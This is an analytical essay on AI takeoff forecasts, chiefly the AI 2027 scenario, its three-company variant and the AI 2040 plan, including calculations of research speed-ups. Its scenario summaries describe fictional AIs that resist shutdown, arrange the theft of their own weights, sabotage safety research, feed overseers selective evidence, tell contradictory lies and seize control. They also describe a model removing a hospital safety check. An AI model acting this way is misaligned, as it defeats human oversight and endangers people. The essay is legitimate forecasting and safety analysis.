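# How fast a frontier AI lab's internal lead could become power over world events: the forecasts, their assumptions and their tests

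## The steps from a private lead to power over events

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. A lab's staff can use a new model as soon as it is trained, while customers wait for the lab to test it, add safeguards and find enough servers to run it. So at any given moment, the best model in the world is probably one that the public can't use. A lab's internal lead is the number of months its best model is ahead of what rivals and the public have.

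For most products, a head start like this is only a commercial advantage, but some forecasters think AI is different because a good enough model can do AI research. A company could use its unreleased model to develop the next one, pull further ahead, and within months or a few years have enough power to change the course of world events without anyone's consent. Scott Alexander, who worked on the 2025 scenario AI 2027, predicts in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that companies accelerating their research this way would release few new models, because they would rather use the resources to accelerate further.

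### What counts as power over events

The strongest form of power over events is a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is the actor that holds them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, points out in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that an actor with this ability might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail. Whether an actor has a DSA also depends on everyone else's strength. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

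Complete domination would be very hard to achieve, and an AI system could cause great harm without it. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a weaker threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning ten million deaths or more. Because this threshold measures damage rather than control, an AI system could reach it and do terrible harm without gaining control of anything.

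Strategic autonomy, the broader concept, is the ability of a lab, a state or an AI system to shape major world events without others being able to stop it. A company would have it if it could decide the outcome of a war by providing or withholding its model, and no government could compel it to choose differently. Successful lobbying doesn't qualify, because the legislature could still vote the other way.

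It matters a great deal which of three parties holds the power. The company's leaders hold it if they control the model and nobody controls them. A government holds it if it directs the lab or takes it over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, hopes for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness. He argues that whoever has superintelligence will dominate whoever lacks it, so the United States must win. The AI systems themselves hold the power if they pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct them.

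*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) divides expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" and "extinction" camps largely agree on how powerful AI will be but disagree about whether its operators can keep control of it. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over many human tasks without giving anyone power over world events.

The holder of power can also change along the way. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which, for example, an engineer hides a backdoor in a system that a state believes it controls. Kokotajlo usually imagines a story involving all three holders, in which AI systems take over the company that built or bought them, and the company then takes over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". Outside observers would wrongly believe that the government was making the decisions.

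### The chain of steps

The forecast has five parts:

1. Research automation: AI systems do the work of AI research, from writing code to choosing experiments.
2. Faster progress: the lab's models improve more quickly than human researchers alone could manage.
3. A wider lead: the gain stays mostly inside the lab, so rivals fall further behind.
4. Conversion: the lab, its government or its AI systems turn better AI into money, weapons, political influence or control of infrastructure.
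5. Reactions: rivals and governments copy, regulate, seize, sabotage or bargain.

Even a very fast automated coder would shorten only part of the research process. *When Decades Become Days*, an analysis of AI 2027, explains that researchers have plenty of ideas but can't tell in advance which will work. Each test takes engineering time, computing power and evaluation. Big gains therefore also require better judgement about which experiments to run.

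Whether progress then speeds up depends on where it comes from. Hardware progress means more or better chips, such as a new data centre that doubles the computing power a lab can use. Software progress means better algorithms and data, such as a training method that produces the same model with half the computing power. Tom Davidson's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy combines computing power and algorithm quality in a single measure, "effective compute". But software progress can be faster and easier to keep secret within one company, because it doesn't require the factories, power stations and suppliers that chips do. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress from software alone, with no additional hardware.

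New algorithms need testing, and tests need chips. Alexander accepts that this slows progress, but thinks cleverer researchers would get more out of the same chips. Part of his evidence is a survey in which AI researchers mostly said that having many AI helpers but no extra computing power would make their work "somewhat faster". They were guessing, since they hadn't tried it, and "somewhat" doesn't specify the size of the effect.

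A lab that is ahead in AI would still have to convert its lead into power. *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace (2014), took up the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. One participant found this too strict, since a project needn't outproduce the world if it can capture the right part of it, such as the armies. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that even at 10,000 times the team would have only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's. The billion-dollar starting budget now looks small (Alexander observed in 2025 that OpenAI was worth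 more than all US car makers except Tesla combined), which lowers the multiple a lab would need but doesn't answer Christiano's point about confiscation.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Two guests of the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez argue that nobody can test a first strike on the actual target, so an attacker can hardly ever be close to certain that one would work, however good its AI is.

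Reactions are last in the list, but they can happen earlier. Alexander imagines China learning that the United States will reach superintelligence three months before China does. China might then consider attacking American data centres, or might strike a deal. In either case it would be reacting to a lead that nobody had yet used.

### Measuring how capable a model is

One measurement that recurs in these forecasts is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes for a 50% success rate, though a correction that March cut recent models' values by up to a fifth. At the original figure, the model would finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours and twenty minutes. The figure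 doesn't measure how long the model itself worked, and 50% is a poor success rate for work that nobody checks. Time horizons have also been growing faster. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's early-2025 doubling time of seven months, whereas *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 89 days for the period since 2024.

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one (ECI), and Anthropic has an internal version (AECI). Points on such a scale mean little by themselves, and converting a lead from points into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. If the best public score rises by 12 points a year, an unreleased model that scores 3 points above the best public one is three months ahead. If everyone's progress becomes twice as fast, the same 3 points are a six-week lead.

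### Where the argument came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, it could design a better one, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that such a machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. Good was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on when the machine is built.

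Good's argument leaves open whether the intelligence explosion would happen in one place. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one project with a self-improving AI could outrun everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations by many teams that trade with and copy each other.

Much of the later vocabulary, including "takeoff", comes from Bostrom's book. Forecasters of research automation now mostly use the word for the period between automated AI coding or research and superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Usage varies, as do the meanings of "slow" and "fast". According to AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and his fast takeoff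 lasts minutes to days.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defines a slow takeoff differently, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which would still be very fast by historical standards. Christiano argues that people work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before they build the thing itself. Whoever built the better AI would therefore face economies and armies that the slightly worse one had already transformed.

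When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this again in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of the human impact. He also thought regulation and bureaucracy could keep weaker systems from having much effect on the economy, so that growth figures would look normal until very late. The dispute matters for the reactions step because governments would get years of unmistakable warning if Christiano is right.

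Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, granted the gradual picture and argued that one project might win anyway. Suppose the future resembles the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Several times in the past 300 years, he claimed, the leading state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Speed history up by that factor and the lead required shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years. Technology projects often have leads of that size, and he saw no reason for leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. (The history is shakier than it sounds. One of his examples sends the Germany of 1939 back to 1910, where it would have been cut off from the trade its army relied on.)

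In the later review, Kokotajlo withdrew the key step because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as when most discoveries are public, the gap in time shrinks a lot. Similarly, if a lab is one year ahead and everybody's work becomes ten times faster, its rivals do that year's work in about five weeks.

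Kokotajlo still held a narrower version of the conclusion, that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. He doesn't explain how he arrived at 30%. In this version, what matters is how much of the relevant progress happens inside one lab and stays there, rather than how long the lab's lead is today.

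### Uncertainty, scenarios and probabilities

A forecast of the whole chain is less likely to be right than a forecast of any one step. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening as forecast, given that the earlier ones did, the chance for all five is 33%. At 60% each, it is 8%. Each step's chance has to take the earlier ones into account because the steps are related. For example, a wide lead is easier to get if AI research speeds up enormously.

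Uncertainty about quantities compounds in the same way. If AI makes a lab's progress two to eight times faster for 3 to 12 months, while its rivals continue at the normal pace, the lab gains between 3 months and 7 years of normal progress on them. Neither range is unreasonable by itself, but together they allow outcomes from a modest product advantage to something like a smaller version of Kokotajlo's 30-year gap.

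However, Sotala warns that a single detailed story is easy to criticise for its "burdensome details", when several different routes could lead to a similar outcome. A low probability for one route therefore doesn't show that the outcome is unlikely.

A scenario forecast describes one concrete path, conditional on its assumptions, with events in order and often with dates. Writing one forces the author to say what happens next, which makes vague steps hard to hide. A probability distribution covers all the paths the forecaster takes seriously and gives each possible date some weight. AI 2027's forecasters produced both. In their story, superintelligence arrives in 2027. *When Decades Become Days* reports that their model also gives a significant chance that nothing like this happens before 2100, and that their best guess had already become slightly slower than the story.

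Some scenarios are written to test a policy rather than to predict events. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Lawfare describes the accompanying roadmap, *AI 2040*, as "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail how a policy would work in practice to see whether it holds up.

A missed date therefore counts more heavily against a story than against a probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives 2028 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, but puts half of the probability after 2032. A story set in 2028 would fairly depict the most likely year, yet have an 85% chance of getting the year wrong. If 2028 passes without the event, the story's date is wrong, but this is only weak evidence against the distribution. If 2045 also passes without it, the distribution looks doubtful too.

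## The AI 2027 scenario and its variants

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from its first useful AI agents in 2025 to superintelligence in December 2027, and then splits into two endings. In the first, AI systems take over the world. In the second, people keep control of the AI, but only a small committee of executives and officials decides what it does. The authors invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real lab, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is also fictional.

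### From coding help to superintelligence

By late 2025 OpenBrain has trained Agent-1, a model that is especially good at helping with AI research, and at first keeps it internal. Its US rivals are three to nine months behind. In early 2026 Agent-1 gives the company a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that its researchers achieve in one week what would take a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, and the multiplier applies only to the algorithms. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 only when competitors' public models have caught up with its previous model.

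DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, largely because China has only 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government starts merging its companies' research, and its spies prepare to steal the weights of an OpenBrain model, the file of numbers needed, along with enough chips, to run it.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it actually holds Agent-2 back because it would rather use it for research. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years.

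In AI 2027, OpenBrain briefs the government in February because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the President listens to advisers from the tech industry and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. China then steals Agent-2 in under two hours.

Agent-3 follows in March. It is a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Experiments still need computing power and each extra coder helps less than the one before, so the multiplier rises only to 4 at first, before reaching 10 by June.

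In July, the other US labs release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, so they are roughly six months behind. They ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the President sides with OpenBrain. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3, and keeps the full model for itself.

By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has a multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25. AI 2027 dates the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, to August, though the story introduces that model, Agent-4, in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed and makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

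The table follows the race ending, in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down.

| Date | Milestone | Lead over US rivals | Lead over China | Kept internal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder (Agent-3) | 3–9 months, the authors' general assumption | Not stated; China has the stolen Agent-2 | Agent-2 and Agent-3 | OpenBrain's leaders, whom the President could stop |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher (Agent-4) | About 6 months in July | 2 months | Agent-3 and Agent-4 | OpenBrain's leaders, with White House support |
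| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human one (Agent-5) | Not stated | 3 months | Agent-4 and Agent-5 | A joint committee of company and government |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence (Agent-5) | Not stated | Not stated | Agent-5, except that senior officials can use it | The committee on paper, and more and more Agent-5 in practice |

AI 2027 can depict both a close race and an enormous capability gap because OpenBrain's lead over China shrinks in calendar time while the amount of research it represents grows. The lead falls from six months in mid-2026 to two in August 2027. Six months at a multiplier of 1.5 is nine months of normal algorithmic progress. Two months at the multipliers OpenBrain reaches over the summer, 10 to 25, is between 20 months and four years of it. DeepCent, with its own multiplier of 10, would need two to five months to make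 that much progress, and OpenBrain would have advanced further by then.

### The vote and the two endings

In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It does better at some safety research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover, although they are prone to false alarms. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times.

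The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask it to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4, and the two endings differ in which side wins.

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes superficial fixes and carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 rather than to follow OpenBrain's rules. From November, Agent-5 manages the committee by making sure it sees reassuring evidence and no alarming evidence. The committee lets it work on defence research, new products and lobbying. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President turns them down because America is winning. By December, cabinet members and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. AI 2027 describes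 this as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of staying in control.

By mid-2028 Agent-5 has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computing power, and officials nearly always do what it recommends. It convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same case about the US in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of robots and factories. In 2029 they agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations but serves the two AI systems that designed it. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In this ending the AI systems hold the power, most of which they acquired with official permission.

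AI 2027 claims that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems too strong to me for the whole plot, since a typical lobbyist couldn't keep every important official's trust for two years while secretly planning against them all. The claim is more plausible for the first months, when the committee already wants to believe that everything is fine.

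In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but its AI research multiplier is only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

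The US President restores the lead by using the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence. He shuts down the AI projects of the five trailing US companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with Safer-4, which does what its operators want. DeepCent's AI is misaligned, and in July it secretly betrays the Chinese government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the suppression of pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup follows.

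The Oversight Committee holds effective control in this ending. It has five to ten tech executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the AI's rules, and members can read each other's conversations with it, which makes it hard for one of them to plot against the rest. During the 2028 election campaign, the opposition candidate unsuccessfully demands that Congress control the AI instead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander also expects that successful alignment would by default concentrate power in a double-digit number of people.

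### The time between superintelligence and control

In the race ending, about two and a half years pass between superintelligence and the killing of humanity. AI 2027 says Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at the end of 2027, but people might still manage to switch it off. Agent-5 therefore waits while they voluntarily hand over more power, not because it needs time to get smarter. Consensus-1 waits for the same reason.

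An AI that got rid of people too early would have nobody to run the power stations or repair the data centres. Alexander therefore expects a misaligned AI to move against humans in 2030 at the earliest, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. He expects AI to have automated most of the economy by about 2029.

How soon the AI could stop cooperating with people depends on how fast robots can build more robots. The United States makes about a million cars a month, and AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the race ending, the special economic zones in the United States and China make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. AI 2027 notes that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and guesses that a fully robotic economy would double in about a year. It adds that doubling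 times of weeks might eventually be possible, because some plants and insects manage it. The comparison with car factories is weak, because they don't make more car factories and they depend on suppliers for steel, electronics and machine tools. If doubling took three years, the AI would have to cooperate with people for much longer, and they would have more time to notice that something was wrong.

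In the slowdown ending, the committee takes formal control of the AI in November 2027, five months before superintelligence exists. Extending American power over China takes roughly two more years.

### What rests on models and what on judgement

Lifland and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the parts of labs and governments, and on feedback from more than 100 people. They wrote the race branch without a particular ending in mind, so its ending is closer to a forecast. They began the slowdown branch with a good outcome in mind and found it harder to write, because they had to get there from a difficult situation. The slowdown ending is one account of how things might go well, and they don't recommend it as a plan.

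AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores to describe events up to the end of 2026. It forecasts the superhuman coder by extrapolating time horizons, and the later milestones by estimating how long human researchers would need and shortening the result to allow for AI help. The time-horizon model gave 2027 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder but 2028 as the median, and the authors' own medians ranged from 2028 to 2030. They also thought the progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking ten weeks or five years. A five-year version would include at least one presidential election between the automation of coding and superintelligence.

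No comparable model supports the political events in AI 2027. The President's decision against nationalisation, the committee's vote and the treaties all come from the authors' judgement, helped by the exercises. The detail in some of these passages can make them look better supported than they are. When Agent-2 is stolen, the attackers copy the weights in 25 pieces from 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in network traffic. This makes the theft seem feasible, but it is no evidence that China would attempt it in February 2027 or succeed. AI 2027 compares forecasting events from Agent-4 onwards to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The forecast is therefore least secure about how a technical lead becomes power over events.

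### Three companies a month apart

In early 2026 several labs seemed to be competing for first place, which made a single dominant company look less realistic. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the story with two US rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that begin 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. DeepCent starts more than six months behind and again steals Agent-2. The other main change is that Agent-4 resists being shut down. The dates stay the same so that readers can see the effect of the new assumptions.

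Closer competition forces the companies to sell their best models sooner, because they need revenue and investment to keep up. In mid-2027 a NeuroMorph model updates the software that dispenses medicine in a hospital network. It removes a safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Public anger leads Congress to require companies to give their models to the Department of Energy for testing. In the original story OpenBrain keeps its best models internal, and most people don't find out what those models can do until the leak in October.

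The one-month lead grows. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in strings of numbers that people can't read, which is more efficient than reasoning in words. Elaris sticks with readable text for longer and falls behind. By October, Elaris and NeuroMorph have merged to compete.

Agent-4, expecting that OpenBrain may shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and allies with DeepCent's AI. After the memo leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, but he has Agent-4 shut down and later transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. By then copies of Agent-4 are running outside the United States. They publish the model's weights and offer its services to foreign governments, and more than a dozen accept.

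In December, Iranian drones attack an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that continued AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The two misaligned systems put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they offer a deal, and Elara-3 and the United States accept a quarter of the resources in space while the misaligned systems get the rest. Nobody has a decisive strategic advantage at this point. The United States and Elara-3 are stronger, but their opponents could do enough damage to make bargaining worthwhile.

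A narrow lead helps in this story mainly because the President can turn to a second advanced model when he shuts down the first. Steven, the scenario's author, argues that more frontier labs make it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment, but also that at least one fails. He also expects more competition to leave less money and computing power for safety, but he gives this little weight here because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment in *AI 2027*.

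The narrow lead explains only part of the improvement, since the scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent. Steven is also more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's exercises. He conceded that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

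The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has five scenarios that vary both the pace of progress and the number of developers. *AI 2027* and its three-company version both assume fast progress, but differ in whether one developer leads or several do. Gradual progress would make a short lead much less valuable. A two-month lead equals more than eight years of normal algorithmic progress at a multiplier of 50, but only four months at a multiplier of 2.

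### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a variant in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, and Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). According to Axios, the proposal would slow research, force labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. In this version a lab can't turn a secret lead into strategic autonomy, because governments can see what it is doing and stop it.

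The group still worries about the pace of AI. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that his median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The delay would allow about a decade to solve alignment, distribute the benefits and avoid concentrating power in a few hands.

Even in this slower scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s despite negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production, according to a footnote from the scenario quoted by a reader of the announcement. That means doubling roughly every 16 months, three times as fast as the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. Governments would therefore still have to manage an economic upheaval while enforcing the deal to postpone superintelligence.

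Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Someone commenting on the group's announcement objected that the scenario leaves out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. The commenter argued that voters dislike the companies, that the Defense Production Act provides a possible legal route, and that a candidate who promised a takeover could beat rivals with more complicated proposals. The commenter added that a government that believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make this deal with China would be unlikely to leave the technology in private hands.

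## Calculating the time from automated coding to superintelligence

In AI 2027's race ending, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain how they calculated this pace in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that the superhuman coder exists in March 2027 and divide the path from there to superintelligence into three gaps between milestones. For each gap, they estimate how long human researchers would take without AI help and how many times faster AI would make them. If people would need four years and AI makes progress ten times faster, the gap takes about five months. The calculation covers only software progress, so it assumes the company uses the chips it already has.

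### The milestones and their dates

An AI system counts as a superhuman coder (SC) if the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for the whole research job, including choosing experiments.

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must be twice as many doublings above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median. If the best researcher is worth three median ones, the SIAR must be worth nine of the best. Superintelligence (ASI) is similarly far above the best professionals in every kind of cognitive work.

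| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) |
| SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| SIAR | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

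The forecast's median date for superintelligence is four months later than the date in the story, because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the forecast after they had settled the plot. This gap hardly matters when the forecast's interval runs from June 2027 to the next century. They give at least a 10% chance that better software alone won't produce superintelligence before 2100.

### How long people would need without AI help

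To estimate the human-only time, imagine that a company has just built a superhuman coder but forbids its staff to use it for research. The same number of people, with the same chips, must now build a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possibilities:

- The coder already is a superhuman AI researcher, or very nearly (15%). People are bad at guessing which skills AI will find hard, and research skill might come along with coding skill.
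- The coder lacks some skills, and teaching them takes no more computing power than training the coder did (25%). The staff would have to build new training exercises, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs. This takes about 2 years.
- Teaching those skills takes much more computing power, so the staff must first find more efficient algorithms (30%). This takes about 5 years.
- There is a scientific obstacle (30%). For example, AI might need far more examples than a human scientist does, or nobody might know how to grade research automatically. This also takes about 5 years.

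Together, the last three cases give a median of about 4 years, though the reasoning is loose. For the scientific obstacle, Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that game-playing AI overcame several comparable barriers in about a decade, between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and EfficientZero, a later system that learns from far less data.

To estimate the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher, they assume that each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI's research ability by a fixed factor. They estimate that the field will have done about 10 years of research at its 2025 rate by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. Matching the best researcher takes another 5 years of research at that rate, which raises the total by a factor of 1.5, to 15. The jump from there to the superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so the total has to grow by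 a factor of 1.5 twice more, to about 34, which takes another 19 years of research at the 2025 rate.

The 5 years in this calculation is a guess, with an 80% interval from 1 to 25 years. The formula magnifies any error in this guess, which accounts for almost the whole range in the table. If the true figure is 1 year, the next gap would take people 2.3 years to cross, compared with 60 years if it is 10 and nearly 400 if it is 25.

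The last gap is about one and a half times as large as the one before it. With median inputs, the formula gives about 80 years, and the simulation's median is 95. The simulation's upper bound of a million years comes from the same magnification, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think this bound is probably too high. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland calls the human-only years the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know even how to ask about them.

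### Why coding a hundred times faster gives a multiplier of five

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the superhuman coder's speed, numbers and skill together make coding about 100 times faster. But coding is only part of research, and if it takes up half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. To make the project five times faster this way, coding would have to take up 80% of the time.

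Most of the fivefold speed-up therefore has to come from elsewhere. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the company to use its abundant coding labour to get more out of its chips. At present, a lab that gave all its chips to its best team would leave many of them idle while the team wrote code. If the team normally had a fifth of the chips, it might work only 1.5 times faster with all of them. Once coding takes almost no time, the team can start a new experiment as soon as the last one ends, and could work nearly five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this more flexible use of chips would make the company's research 1.5 to 3 times faster on average.

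They add smaller gains from the following sources:

- running smaller experiments where these are good enough (1.2 to 2)
- catching bugs early and stopping experiments that have clearly failed (1.2 to 2)
- testing more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5).

They then apply a discount factor of 0.8 to 1 because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The factors multiply to 5.8, which they round down to 5.

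This method may overestimate how much AI speeds up research. When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended it to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as too high. They also cite a 2024 survey in which five current or former lab employees imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Asked directly, the employees expected overall progress to be about 5 times faster, but their estimates for the individual factors multiplied to 14. If the coder's multiplier of 5.8 is inflated in the same proportion, the true figure is about 2. However, the calculation also ignores any help the coder gives with choosing experiments, which would raise the multiplier.

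### Researchers' surveys and research taste

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland mostly use surveys. They start by imagining that everyone at the company works 30 times faster but has no more chips, which leaves a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. In a small poll, AI safety researchers thought that losing 90% of their computing power would cut their speed to about 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40%, because work at frontier labs depends more on computing power. Extrapolating to a thirtieth, they get 22% of normal speed, and 30 times 22% is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make the answer nearly 8, but this is a small error compared with the guesses around it.)

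Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the 7 by 3 because there are also 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because every worker is as good as the company's best. They then roughly halve the result because the workers are so similar, which leaves 26. In a second calculation, they start from the lab employees' direct answer of 5, double it to count only software progress, since the survey asked about all AI progress, and multiply by the same 2.5 to get about 24. They settle on 25. The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two calculations share the factor of 2.5 and the other adjustments are mostly guesses.

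Kokotajlo and Lifland based the 2.5 on answers from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the friend's company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25. A real company already has some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root to get 2.5.

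The friends attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. A researcher with twice as much taste learns as much from one experiment as a colleague does from two. The superintelligent AI researcher is two steps above the superhuman one, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by 3.25 for each step, or about 10 in total, and get 250. The same eight answers therefore account for a factor of 25 in the 250.

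Extending this reasoning to superintelligence would multiply the figure by about 18. They reduce this multiplier to 8, because they expect returns to fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence, and get 2,000. They defend such large numbers by arguing that research taste varies enormously between people and shows no sign of levelling off at the top, so the best human is probably well below the limit. This makes a higher ceiling plausible, but we can't infer from it how fast AI would approach that ceiling.

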